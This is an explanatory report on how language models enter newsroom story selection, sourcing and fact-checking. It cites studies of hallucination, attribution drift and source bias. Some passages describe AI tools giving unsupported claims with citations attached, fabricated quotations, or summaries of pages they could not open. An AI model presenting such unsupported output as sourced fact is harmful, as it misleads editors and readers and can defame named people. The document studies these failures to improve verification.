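# Generative AI in News Verification: Where Errors and Bias Enter the Newsroom and Which Checks Catch Them

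## How news is selected and checked, and where language models come in

Reporters and editors now use language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look for leads, read documents, draft and shorten articles, write headlines and check claims. By one estimate, a model wrote part or all of 9.1% of new articles in US newspapers in the summer of 2025. These uses affect routines, most of them older than computers, that newsrooms built to keep false or slanted material out of print. The routines consist of gatekeeping, in which a newsroom selects, shapes or rejects information before publication, and verification, in which it checks a claim, quotation or identity against evidence independent of the text that contains it.

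### One story and its gates

In an invented example, a town council announces in a press release that it will close the public swimming pool because, according to the council leader, Ann Marsh, repairs would cost £2.4 million. A news editor decides whether to assign a reporter to it for the morning, based on how interesting the story is and what staff and space are available. At this point nobody has checked any of the claims in the release.

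The reporter does most of the checking. She rings Marsh and the swimming club, and asks the council for the survey behind the figure. Asking for the survey follows the standard advice in Zamith's *Verifying Information*, which tells reporters to find several sources that agree and to get as close as they can to the original one. If a police spokesperson says crime fell by five per cent, for example, they should ask for the data. After making these checks, the reporter writes a draft, choosing the opening, the people to quote and the facts to leave out.

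Editors then look for gaps, claims that make no sense and anything a named person could sue over. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish edition of a 1972 study, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described this stage at an American daily with a circulation of about 250,000. Copy went up through a chain of editors to an assistant managing editor, who made the final judgement on each story, and reprimands came back down the same chain. Editors sometimes verified facts themselves. When a landlord said someone was repairing the boiler in a freezing building, the city editor rang the building, learned that nobody was, and added this to the story.

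Most editing checks whether a draft is consistent with itself and with what the editor already knows. Some publications therefore also employ a fact-checker. *Fact Checking in Science Journalism*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's science journalism programme (MIT KSJ), recommends using someone from outside the team that produced the piece, since the writer and editor may have grown too close to it. People also use "fact-checking" for the work of organisations such as PolitiFact, which test politicians' public statements. In *Verification and Fact Checking*, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, distinguishes fact-checking from verification, which he describes as a technique used by fact-checkers and other journalists.

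A copy editor or web producer, who has usually done none of the reporting, writes the headline and phone alert and checks both against the article. Another editor decides where the article appears on the site. If Marsh or a reader complains afterwards, an editor checks the reporter's notes and decides whether to change the text and whether to tell readers about the change.

### Gatekeeping research

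The gatekeeping metaphor comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. As White (1964) summarises it in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a news item travels through channels that have gates at certain points. Each gate operates under either impartial rules or a gatekeeper, a person or group with the power to let the item in or keep it out.

In 1949, David Manning White, a journalism professor, studied how one wire editor selected the news, and he published the result in 1950. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, worked at a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. He chose which national and international stories to print from those supplied by wire services, also called news agencies. For a week in February, he kept every story he rejected, and after finishing his pages at one in the morning, he wrote his reasons on the rejected copy. That week he received roughly 12,400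 column inches from three agencies and used 1,297, about a tenth.

Some of Mr. Gates's reasons for rejecting dispatches were personal. He wrote "He's too Red" on one and a remark about not caring for suicides on another. One evening all three agencies sent a cardinal's complaint about the reporting of a trial, and he rejected it each time. He later admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White concluded that selection was "highly subjective", but his tally supports a more mixed reading. Of the 1,333 reasons he counted, 640 concerned space or the late hour, and a story that arrived at eight in the evening had a better chance than the same story at eleven. Hardly any concerned whether a dispatch was true ("B.S." and "Propaganda" come closest), and Mr. Gates seems to have left that question to the agencies.

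Later researchers paid more attention to what reached the editor's desk. Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin in 1956 and, as White recounts, found that they were passive and made no truly critical examination of the incoming copy. Gold and Simmons, whose study Whitney (1982) cites, looked at 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press circuit. They ranked 13 categories of news by how much the agency supplied and by how much the papers printed. The two rankings agreed with a coefficient of .915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Mr. Gates's figures show a similar pattern. Labour news made up 5.5% of both what he received and what he used, and disasters 3.4% of both, although he cut human-interest stories from 35% to 23%. An editor can reject nine stories in ten and still print much the same mix of topics as the agency supplied, and the same could happen in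 a newsroom that lets a model gather or rank its incoming material.

Pamela Shoemaker, first alone and later with Tim Vos, sorted the influences on a gatekeeper into levels. Her 1991 version has five: the individual, the routines of the work, the organisation, forces outside the media, and society and culture. Mr. Gates's dislike of suicide stories is an individual influence, his full pages at eleven o'clock are a routine one, and his liking for stories slanted to suit his paper's editorial policy is an organisational one. *Factors affecting tv editing and responsive strategy* (Hsu, 2010) applied the five levels to 24-hour television news. Its survey of 127 television editors found that personal taste influenced younger and more junior editors more, and that time was the main influence among the routines.

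A language model does not fit neatly into one of these levels because it is both a newsroom routine and an outside company's product. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) proposes the design of the system as a new level. The researchers gave 50 journalism tasks to four AI agents, programs in which a model plans its own searches and writes up the results. All four ran on the same older Anthropic model. The one agent whose filtering the researchers could follow stage by stage rejected 71.7% of its sources. In the designs that relied on ready-made software frameworks, much of the filtering was hidden inside the software, whereas Mr. Gates could write his reasons on the copy. Mean accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 84.7%, and *Robo-Reporters* recommends the top scorer to newsrooms that want accuracy, but the differences between designs were not statistically significant.

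### What journalists check and what they take on trust

Press councils and codes of ethics treat accuracy as a central standard, but *Accuracy In Journalism* notes that online outlets have often published news before verifying it.

Tuchman asked what reporters do when they cannot verify a claim in time. In her example, a senator claims that the United States trails the Soviet Union in a type of missile. The reporter cannot test this before the deadline, and perhaps never could. He can establish that the senator said it, and journalists treat "X said A" as a fact even when A is false. So he asks the defence secretary, who calls the claim false, and he prints both statements. Reporters also added supporting facts, used quotations from other people to express opinions, and placed the most material facts first. A supporting fact settled one dispute over an obituary, when an editor who had objected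 to the phrase "master musician" withdrew the objection on learning that the dead man had played with John Philip Sousa.

Tuchman called this a "strategic ritual". She uses "ritual" in the sociologist Everett Hughes's sense of a routine procedure with little or only tangential bearing on its purpose, and it is strategic because it defends reporters against editors, critics and libel suits. The procedures she describes are evidence that a reporter tried to be objective, but they cannot show that the reporter succeeded. They also leave visible marks, such as a quotation, a named official or an opposing view, and a model trained on many news articles can produce all of these without anyone having interviewed a source.

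Despite the ritual, newspapers printed some statements that nobody had checked. One editor told Tuchman that everyone said Senator Eugene McCarthy appealed to intellectuals and that the papers printed it without documentation, though he did not know whether it was true.

Ivor Shapiro and three colleagues borrowed Tuchman's phrase for a study of 28 Canadian newspaper journalists, which Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, described in detail. Almost all of the journalists asked sources to spell their names. Some recorded and transcribed their interviews, while others went back to the tape only when they had trouble hearing or feared a lawsuit. They generally did not check facts about a source's own past. Overall, they checked small, easily verified facts but often did not check larger, vaguer claims unless those were defamatory. Hong (2013) reports that the researchers called this a "discipline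 of compromise". Half of the journalists had recently won awards and all of them were describing their own work from memory, so journalists' usual checking is probably somewhat less thorough than the study suggests.

For *Trust and Trustworthy Sourcing in Finnish Online Journalism*, Manninen (2019) observed 21 online journalists in seven newsrooms and followed the production of more than 100 news items. Over half of the items contained unverified information, and the journalists rarely tried to reach more than one source, though the sources they used were mostly highly credible. Time pressure may not fully explain this. *To check or not to check?*, a study of Dutch journalists, examined in-depth stories that originated inside the newsroom, which have looser deadlines. It found that the journalists did not always check even these stories and seldom gave lack of time as the reason.

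In the largest count, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues compared 2,207 domestic stories published by five British national newspapers in spring 2006 with agency copy and press releases. Some 60% came wholly or mainly from such material. One *Times* story under a reporter's name copied a Ministry of Defence release almost word for word. Half of the stories showed some attempt to verify the main source or put it in context, but fewer than one in five did so meaningfully. This measure misses checks that left no trace in print, such as a phone call confirming a release. Editorial pages in the national press had nearly tripled since 1985, while the number of journalists had hardly changed. Overstretched reporters were already rewriting press releases by hand, which a language model can do faster.

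### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the article is finished. In training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic tests judge to be good.

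Next-token prediction explains the fluency of language models and many of their errors. Suppose an editor asks a model for a report on a pool closure and tells it only that the council has decided on it. Reports of this kind nearly always give a cost and quote somebody, so the model is likely to produce both. Developers train models to admit when they lack a figure, with imperfect success. But choosing the next token does not involve checking the council's accounts, and an invented £3 million reads as smoothly as a real one. Hallucination is the usual term for output that the source material does not support, whether the model invented it or overstated something in the source.

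Retrieval reduces the problem by giving the model source text. The system turns the request into a search, fetches passages from the web or the newsroom's own documents, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model still writes token by token, but the fetched text now affects the probabilities, and the editor can compare the answer with a source. However, the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misreport a passage it has. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three AI systems were asked an open question whose answer was in a publicly accessible German investigation. Two failed to find the figures and the third gave wrong ones. Once the researchers supplied the web address, all three answered correctly. The case doesn't give a failure rate, but it suggests that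 a reporter who already knows the right document is much more likely to get a correct answer than one who relies on the model to find it.

Even with a good source, a text can be faithful without being accurate. It is faithful if it agrees with its source and accurate if it agrees with the facts. For example, if the council's surveyor put the repairs at £1.4 million but the press release gives a different figure, a model's summary that repeats the release's figure is faithful but inaccurate.

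- It writes that Marsh put the cost at £2.4 million. The summary is faithful, and readers come away with a figure that is a million pounds too high.
- It drops Marsh and writes that repairs would cost £2.4 million. Her claim is now the newspaper's own statement, a change known as attribution drift.
- It writes that a surveyor put the cost at £1.4 million. This happens to be true, but nothing in the release supports it, and an editor should cut it or find the survey.

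Comparing the summary with the release exposes the second and third errors. The first error is in the release itself, so finding it requires verification through the phone call or the request for the survey.

A summary can also mislead by leaving things out, even when the source supports every sentence in it. Yu and colleagues had models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The adapted versions always kept the main idea, but they kept only about 75% of the information the researchers marked as essential. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by roughly five percentage points.

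### Where models enter the path

Models now have tasks at every gate that the pool story passed through.

| Gate | What a model may do | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Sort incoming releases and posts, suggest stories | A story that the model ranks low never reaches an editor |
| Reporting | Search, read documents, transcribe interviews, propose questions | A missed document or an invented quotation |
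| Draft | Turn notes or a release into an article | A detail that the notes do not support |
| Edit | Shorten, correct, check claims | A lost qualification or a wrong verdict |
| Headline | Write headlines, summaries and alerts | A claim stronger than the article's |
| Publication | Translate and adapt the article for different readers | A version that no editor reads |
| Correction | Draft replies to complaints | A confident defence of a mistake |

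Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region and found several of these uses in daily practice. A journalist in China had used ChatGPT and Claude for early background research. An editor at a German public broadcaster used a model to draft answers to audience complaints, and sometimes used her own AI assistant because the approved tool did not meet her needs. Someone at a media technology company produced ten short versions of a master article and checked them for factual accuracy. An editor who approves the finished text sees little of the searching that shaped it. Human review, in which a person reads and approves the output, is often the last safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, weakens that review.

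Published mistakes can do serious harm. If a model attaches another councillor's fraud charge to Marsh's name, she may lose her reputation and the newspaper may face a libel suit. Tuchman found that such suits were rare but could endanger a paper's finances and disrupt the newsroom, because staff have to testify. Readers who see a wrong figure for a repair bill a week before a council election, or a wrong date for the vote, may act on the error before they see a correction.

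Errors also spread from one outlet to the next. Lewis and colleagues describe a front-page *Daily Telegraph* story about broken pipes at Wembley stadium. Most of its key facts and quotations had appeared in the previous day's agency copy, and the rest in two other newspapers. Much of the content that Manninen watched Finnish journalists produce came from stories already in print or online. Models can feed such copies back into reporting. One journalist told Yu and colleagues that when she researched a subject she had covered before, the model returned only her own earlier coverage. Another found that a promising source was an obscure outlet reposting someone else's material. Three articles that all give £2.4 million do not confirm the figure if each took it from the council's press release. The reporter still has one source and still needs the survey.

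## Choosing stories and sources with a model

The press release about the swimming pool reaches the newsroom with hundreds of other items, including council papers, agency copy, social media posts and readers' emails. An editor can spare only seconds for each. A language model can process them all and produce a shortlist, but then the editor never looks at most of the items.

### From incoming items to a shortlist

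Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, describe a filter of this kind and print its full prompt. Its beat is generative AI in newsrooms, which one of the researchers covers as a reporter. The filter runs once a day:

1. Google Alerts finds new articles that match keywords such as "AI" and "journalism", and a program downloads their text.
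2. The program sends each article to a model together with the prompt.
3. The model extracts the leads. A lead here is a specific use of generative AI in a newsroom, and one article may contain several.
4. The model scores each lead from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness.
5. The program puts the leads in a spreadsheet with their descriptions and scores, and the reporter chooses from it.

A typical run took 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

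The prompt states the news values in ordinary sentences. A lead should score high if it is relevant to contemporary issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy and makes sense to a general audience. Making sense to a general audience counts double, so a newsroom that copied the rule would push complicated stories down the list. The prompt also includes the questions "Is it true?" and "Is it new?", but the article is the model's only evidence. The model might reasonably give the pool closure a 4 because many residents swim there, but that score would not show whether the repairs cost £2.4 million.

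### How well the filter matched human judgement

To test the extraction step, three of the researchers read 20 articles and listed 75 leads in them. They then ran five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on the same articles. The best, o3, returned 79 leads, of which 72 were on the list. Its precision, the share of returned leads that were correct, was 72/79, or 0.91. Its recall, the share of the listed leads that it found, was 72/75, or 0.96. The F1 score combines the two:

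F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

o3 had an F1 of 0.94. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by returning everything. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, did worst, with 24 false alarms, 15 missed leads and an F1 of 0.76. A newsroom that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its tests.

Scoring newsworthiness was harder. The best model on this measure, o4-mini, came within one point of the average human score for 92% of the leads it rated, but it matched the score exactly for only 46%. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. Measured by squared error, all five models did worse than a rule that gives every lead the same score, the overall human average. Agreement among the humans was also low, ranging from 0.03 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

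The researchers had refined the prompt on articles from the same collection, which may have inflated these results. In a one-week field test with o3, the filter extracted 274 leads from 89 articles, and the reporter rated a random 20 of them. The model's score was within one point of the reporter's in 46.7% of cases, down from 86% for o3 in the first test. When the researchers counted a score of 4 or more as high, precision and recall were both 0.50. Still, three leads that both the model and the reporter rated high were new to the reporter.

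Twenty leads are too few to establish an error rate, but the model's disagreements with the reporter show where it lacked beat expertise. It overrated vague descriptions such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter would not pursue without concrete details, and underrated leads about modest technology that had a real effect on a newsroom. A council reporter might similarly know that Marsh has announced the pool's closure twice before, which the press release is unlikely to mention. Four of the leads were duplicates, because the model processed each article separately. Its descriptions also often lacked what the reporter needed to start work, such as named people to contact.

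An editor could write some of this knowledge into the prompt. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such judgement written criteria can capture. They used records of real choices, including which press releases news outlets picked up and which stories editors put on homepages. They compared a model that learned directly from the texts and choices with one that could use only written criteria and small programs. In journalism, the criteria accounted for at least 85% of the preference they could predict. But they found these criteria by running several search algorithms over many examples, so four news values in a prompt probably capture much less. Their journalism data also include what readers clicked on and shared, not just editors' choices. Across the fields studied, written criteria tended to fall short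 when a work was novel or surprising, as news often is.

A newsroom can also skip the written criteria and train a model on editors' past decisions. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected about 363,000 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages. For 31 outlets, they trained models to predict which of two neighbouring articles the editors had displayed more prominently. They then used some of these models to rank policies of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors as possible leads. The model trained on the Weather Channel's homepage, for example, favoured environmental policies. Of the journalists who saw the results, 81% were impressed and would consider using such a system. But the researchers had no editor's ranking of the policies to compare with, so they could not tell whether the models had picked the right ones. A model trained this way also learns to rank low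 the kinds of stories its editors habitually overlooked.

### Stories lost among the rejects

In the field test by Hagar and colleagues, the reporter judged only leads that the filter had extracted. The test therefore did not penalize the filter for stories that the alerts or the model had missed, which are hard to find.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 items a day, of which 20 deserve coverage. The filter flags 60 items and catches 18 of the 20.

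| | Deserves coverage | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Rejected | 2 | 938 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% and precision is 30%. The editor sees all 42 false alarms because she has to dismiss them, but the two missed stories are among 940 items that nobody opens. One might be the pool closure, if the council titled the release "Leisure estate: update". She will probably learn of it only when a rival publishes it or a swimmer calls.

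To look for lost stories, she reads 50 rejects at random each day. The chance that her sample misses the first lost story is 890/940, and if it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 889/939. The chance of missing both is therefore about 90%, so she finds a lost story on only about 10% of days. To have a 90% chance of finding one on a given day, she would have to read about 640 rejects.

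Combining the checks helps a little. After 30 days she has read 1,500 rejects and can expect to have found about three lost stories. But finding three is consistent with anything from one lost story every two or three days to five or six a day.

This imbalance can also lead a newsroom to adjust the filter in the wrong direction. Suppose the editor complains about the false alarms, and the developers raise the score an item needs to be flagged. The filter now flags 30 items and catches 15 good ones. Precision has risen from 30% to 50% and the shortlist looks better, but the newsroom now misses five good stories a day instead of two.

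Mr. Gates kept the dispatches he rejected, so White could study them. A newsroom can likewise store the stories its filter rejects, along with their scores. Reading the highest-scoring rejects first will turn up near misses more quickly than reading a random sample. It won't find a story that the model got completely wrong and scored 1, so some of the checks should stay random.

### Which sources reach the reporter

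Models also affect which sources a reporter sees once an editor has chosen the story. *Robo-Reporters*, by Kraishan and colleagues, calls its four AI agents gatekeepers, but the researchers assigned all 50 tasks, such as checking a claim or building a timeline, so the agents never decided what to cover. The paper also reports that 71.7% of sources were rejected. This figure comes from the one agent with a full log, which consulted about 15 sources per task and cited about four. The researchers counted the rest as rejected, although the agent never extracted the full text of more than half of the sources it consulted. The figure therefore doesn't show how many sources the agent judged unreliable.

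Each agent did each task only once, so the study can't show how much results would vary between runs. Software scored accuracy by matching keywords and comparing texts for similarity. All four designs cited Wikipedia more than any other site, and it made up between 10% and 20% of each design's citations.

Yu and colleagues asked journalists about this stage of the work. Many of the 16 people they interviewed had adapted general-purpose AI tools to their own needs, through the choice of model, standing instructions and the documents they supplied. These settings help decide which sources a journalist sees, and often nobody else in the newsroom reviews them. The researchers call the resulting range of material a "source horizon", and sources can drop out of it at four points:

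- **Existence online.** An original interview or a piece of local knowledge may not be on the web at all.
- **Retrieval.** A journalist in China was researching a Middle Eastern foundation, and her tool could not find material in Arabic. It also could not reach WeChat's official accounts, where many Chinese companies publish their announcements.
- **Presentation.** A journalist at a German public broadcaster found that different wordings of a question produced opposing answers, each supported by sources from the same outlet.
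- **Selection.** A reporter at a state-affiliated Chinese outlet gave priority to government websites, large news organisations and academic journals.

Nine of the interviewees described limitations they had met in their own work. They mostly treated these as technical faults that they could fix with a better prompt, more context or extra work of their own. "That's obviously a prompt error," an editor said of a draft with too much technical detail. Interviewees worried that personalised news for readers could lead to echo chambers and a loss of shared knowledge, but they seldom applied the same concern to their own research tools.

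Treating a gap as a technical fault works if the journalist notices it. The journalist in China knew that WeChat was missing and searched it herself. But a fluent answer gives no sign that a source is missing, and a tool set up around a reporter's habits may keep returning familiar material. The reporter at the state-affiliated outlet said they could show a source for every sentence in an article, but that check cannot reveal sources the tool left out. Some interviewees also saw benefits, including an editor who said that journalists tend to go back to the same experts and that AI could suggest a wider range.

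On 31 October 2026, Yu and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by giving four research tasks, including the German case described earlier, to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.

| Source | Open question | Question with the web address |
|---|---|---|
| German investigation of a factory's groundwater permit | Two systems found no figures; Gemini gave 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres | All three correctly gave 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres |
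| Facebook post by Brisbane's council, and a WeChat article | Not part of the test | Five of six answers admitted that the system could not open the page; Gemini described a suspended waste collection without citing a source |
| Extra table in a study of heat-wave deaths in China | All three referred to the main findings; none gave the table's estimate of 1,308 deaths | GPT-6 gave the estimate, Claude could not open the file, and Gemini gave a partial answer without it |

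The researchers did not test a search engine for comparison, so the results do not show that models miss more than Google does. But systems can fail in different ways, and some failures are worse for a reporter than others. A reporter who sees that an answer is incomplete will go to the original source, while one who gets wrong figures, such as Gemini's permit figures, might not.

Models also select facts within a story. When the researchers had models adapt articles for different readers, the versions kept different essential facts. One article described a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing. One model's version for readers with limited German mentioned that safety requirements would stay in force, but its version for young readers omitted this. An editor who checked only the first version would have missed the omission. The researchers used software to judge which facts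 each version kept, and its judgements matched people's in 91% of the 103 cases they checked by hand.

### Bias by region, language and outlet

Larger studies have measured which outlets AI systems draw on. For *Web search in Latin America* (2026), Kerche, Hafner and colleagues sent 49,207 requests about 1,901 recent events in nine countries to three search engines and four language models with web search. They varied the language of the question and the apparent location of the user. For people searching from their own country in their own language, only 41.3% of the outlets returned by the search engines were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For tourists, emigrants and foreigners, the difference varied from model to model.

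The models also tended to draw on a narrower set of outlets, most clearly when the question was in English. In local languages the results were mixed, and Grok's sources were more varied than those of the search engines. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and two were small, cheap versions, so the exact gaps may have changed. Kerche and colleagues also had to count GPT's sources differently because they could see only the pages it cited. For the other systems, they counted everything retrieved.

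The language of a question can affect how often AI systems cite state-controlled media. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, analysed citations in answers to real users' questions. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. People who write in Russian may also ask about different subjects from those who write in English, which would explain part of it. State outlets had an advantage over commercial outlets of similar size because the systems cited state outlets roughly in proportion to their web traffic, but cited the commercial ones much less than their traffic would predict. A reporter working on a Russian story could ask in Russian and English and compare the sources, but she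 would still have to find out who owns them.

The outlet's name also affects which article a model chooses, even when the text stays the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models choose among articles about 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet per event. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped them. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets more when they could see the names. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the skew and sometimes increased it.

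Human editors also use an outlet's reputation as evidence, with some justification. But when the labels were swapped, the models favored articles because of outlet names that did not belong to them, a weakness that a convincing fake site could exploit. Khan and colleagues' findings suggest that a newsroom should remove outlet names before a model compares articles, rather than ask it to ignore them. The editor can then restore the names and judge the sources' reliability herself.

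### Human bias and shared models

A model's bias matters most where it is worse than that of the human selection it replaces, which is itself far from even. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news coverage of landslides worldwide with two disaster databases. The news over-reported Southern and Western Europe and high-income countries, and under-reported South-Eastern Asia. Some of this is deliberate, since German readers have more reason to care about a landslide in Italy. But a filter that learns from such coverage, or scores items by their relevance to a German audience, is likely to reproduce the pattern. A preference built into a popular model could also affect every newsroom that uses it, whereas Mr. Gates's dislike of suicide stories affected one paper in the Midwest.

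Some evidence suggests that buying different models would only partly solve this. Khan and colleagues found that where models had strong preferences among outlets, their rankings were strongly correlated. Carragher compared five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that their citations were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated on a few outlets as web traffic was. The systems' rankings of outlets had a typical correlation of 0.65, compared with about 0.26 expected if the only link between them were a shared tendency to cite popular sites. However, all five systems answered questions from the same collection, which probably raised the correlation. AI answers also cite few sources, so some concentration may be unavoidable.

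None of these studies compared what newsrooms published before and after they adopted a model, so it is still an inference that models make newsrooms more alike. Some newsrooms were already alike, such as the Iowa dailies that shared an Associated Press circuit. To measure the effect of models, researchers would have to follow several newsrooms that receive the same material and record what each one published and rejected.

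## Researching documents and gathering quotations

Once an editor has chosen the pool closure as a story, a reporter has to find out what the council knew when it decided to close the pool. Suppose the council answers her request with 300 documents, including minutes, emails, contracts and the surveyor's report. Reading them all could take a week, so she uploads the files to a model and asks what the repairs would cost and who gave that figure.

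### From a question to a cited answer

A typical document tool uses retrieval and works in five steps:

1. The software extracts the text of each file and cuts it into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question.
3. It picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
4. The model receives those passages with the question and writes an answer.
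5. The tool attaches citations, which link sentences in the answer to passages in the files.

Some tools skip the search and give the model every document at once. This works only if the documents fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time.

Any of these steps can leave the answer unsupported by the documents. A badly scanned survey may yield garbled figures. If the text is split between "Councillor Marsh said" and her words, the second passage no longer identifies the speaker. The search may rank the press release, which uses "repair costs", above a survey that only mentions "remedial works". The model can then overstate what a passage says, and a citation can lead to a page that covers the right subject but does not contain the claim.

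*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether quotations supported medical claims that models had to back with a source's exact words. Another model judged the claims that had at least one quotation that really was in the source. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, 99.5% of these claims passed a lenient standard but only 62.4% passed a strict one. Claims of under 25 words passed the strict standard 77.2% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those of 35 words or more. One likely reason is that a long sentence makes several assertions and the quotation covers only some of them. The older GPT-5 mini scored 79.0% with little difference by length, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Still, a reporter who clicks on a citation should check each part of the sentence separately.

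Research tools that divide the work among several agents add another place for errors to enter. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through one such system, AI-Q. In one example, an agent that gathers material gave two figures on how much pension investors put into infrastructure, citing a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The evaluation found that the citation did not adequately support them. The coordinating agent then repeated both figures with the citation attached. A reader of the final text would see precise percentages and a link to a respectable institution, with no sign of the earlier error.

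### Three tools and 300 documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools a task much like a reporter's. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Their five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a request for the arguments in a single Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

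They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. They used the July and August 2025 versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded files and cites them. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it produced 10 answers, while the other two produced 15 each.

One of the researchers read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% each for Gemini and ChatGPT. The results section lists hallucinations in 4 of 10 Gemini answers and 6 of 15 ChatGPT answers, but according to the methods section, ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers. The two counts appear to be swapped, which doesn't affect the percentages. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Switching the counts back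 gives a total of 36 hallucinations. The five rated most severe are 14% of that total, which matches the paper's figure. The printed counts would give 31 hallucinations and a share of 16%.

The sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence. Two faulty answers out of 15 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 40%. If all three tools were equally prone to error, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Only one reader judged the answers, so there was no second opinion on what counted as a hallucination. Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional.

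The researchers credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower hallucination rate and conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. That is plausible, but they tested whole products, so they could not isolate the cause. Retrieval alone can't explain the gap, because ChatGPT used it too. The weaker tools, ChatGPT and Gemini, hallucinated even on a narrow question that named two documents, a Supreme Court ruling and a *Washington Post* article, and asked how they differed. This happened however many other documents were loaded.

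The errors came in clusters, so a reporter who finds one unsupported sentence in an answer has good reason to distrust the rest of it.

### Attribution drift

In the TikTok study, most errors came from models adding unsupported descriptions or turning opinions into facts, rather than getting names or numbers wrong. The models said that an article was "written for a general audience" and a filing was "intended for legal practitioners", though the documents didn't support either description. They presented a senator's view from a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers, and repeated a source's concerns, quoted in a news article, without attribution. The pool story showed the same attribution drift earlier, when the £2.4 million figure was no longer attributed to Marsh.

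Drift can happen gradually. In an invented set of minutes, the first version below is what the clerk wrote, and each later version is a plausible summary of the one before it:

- Cllr Marsh told the committee she had been advised that repairs could cost up to £2.4 million.
- Marsh said repairs could cost £2.4 million.
- Repairs are expected to cost £2.4 million.
- The £2.4 million repair bill forced the council to close the pool.

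The first step removes the unnamed adviser and "up to", the second removes Marsh, and the third adds a cause. All four versions have the correct figure, so an editor who compares only the numbers will approve them all. The second step also removes the one claim the reporter could easily have proved, that Marsh said it, and makes the newspaper responsible for the figure.

Hagar and colleagues found vague hedges, such as "is seen as," with no indication of who held the view. Without a name, a reporter cannot assess whether that person was in a position to know or had a stake in the claim.

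They advise checking interpretation as strictly as facts, by asking whether the document makes the argument or merely mentions the subject, and who made the claim. Asking the tool for a table instead of an essay helps, with columns for the claim, the speaker, the document, the page and the exact words. A blank in the speaker column is much easier to notice than a missing "according to" in a smooth paragraph. The model may still enter the wrong name, so the reporter has to check it against the original page.

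The study concludes that models overinterpret more than they fabricate, but its annotations include several fabricated quotations. ChatGPT also described a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, though the document it cited did not contain that claim.

### Asking the web

Reporters also put questions to assistants that search the web. The European Broadcasting Union's (EBU's) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest international tests of how these assistants handle news, is now about a year and a half old. The EBU and the BBC coordinated 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for the test. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions and some of their own. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, including 2,709 to the shared questions.

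Of those 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. Accuracy problems were significant in 20% of answers, and an answer could have both kinds. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about a third.

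The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the graders usually knew the coverage well. They were also grading products that compete with their employers for an audience, which may have made them stricter.

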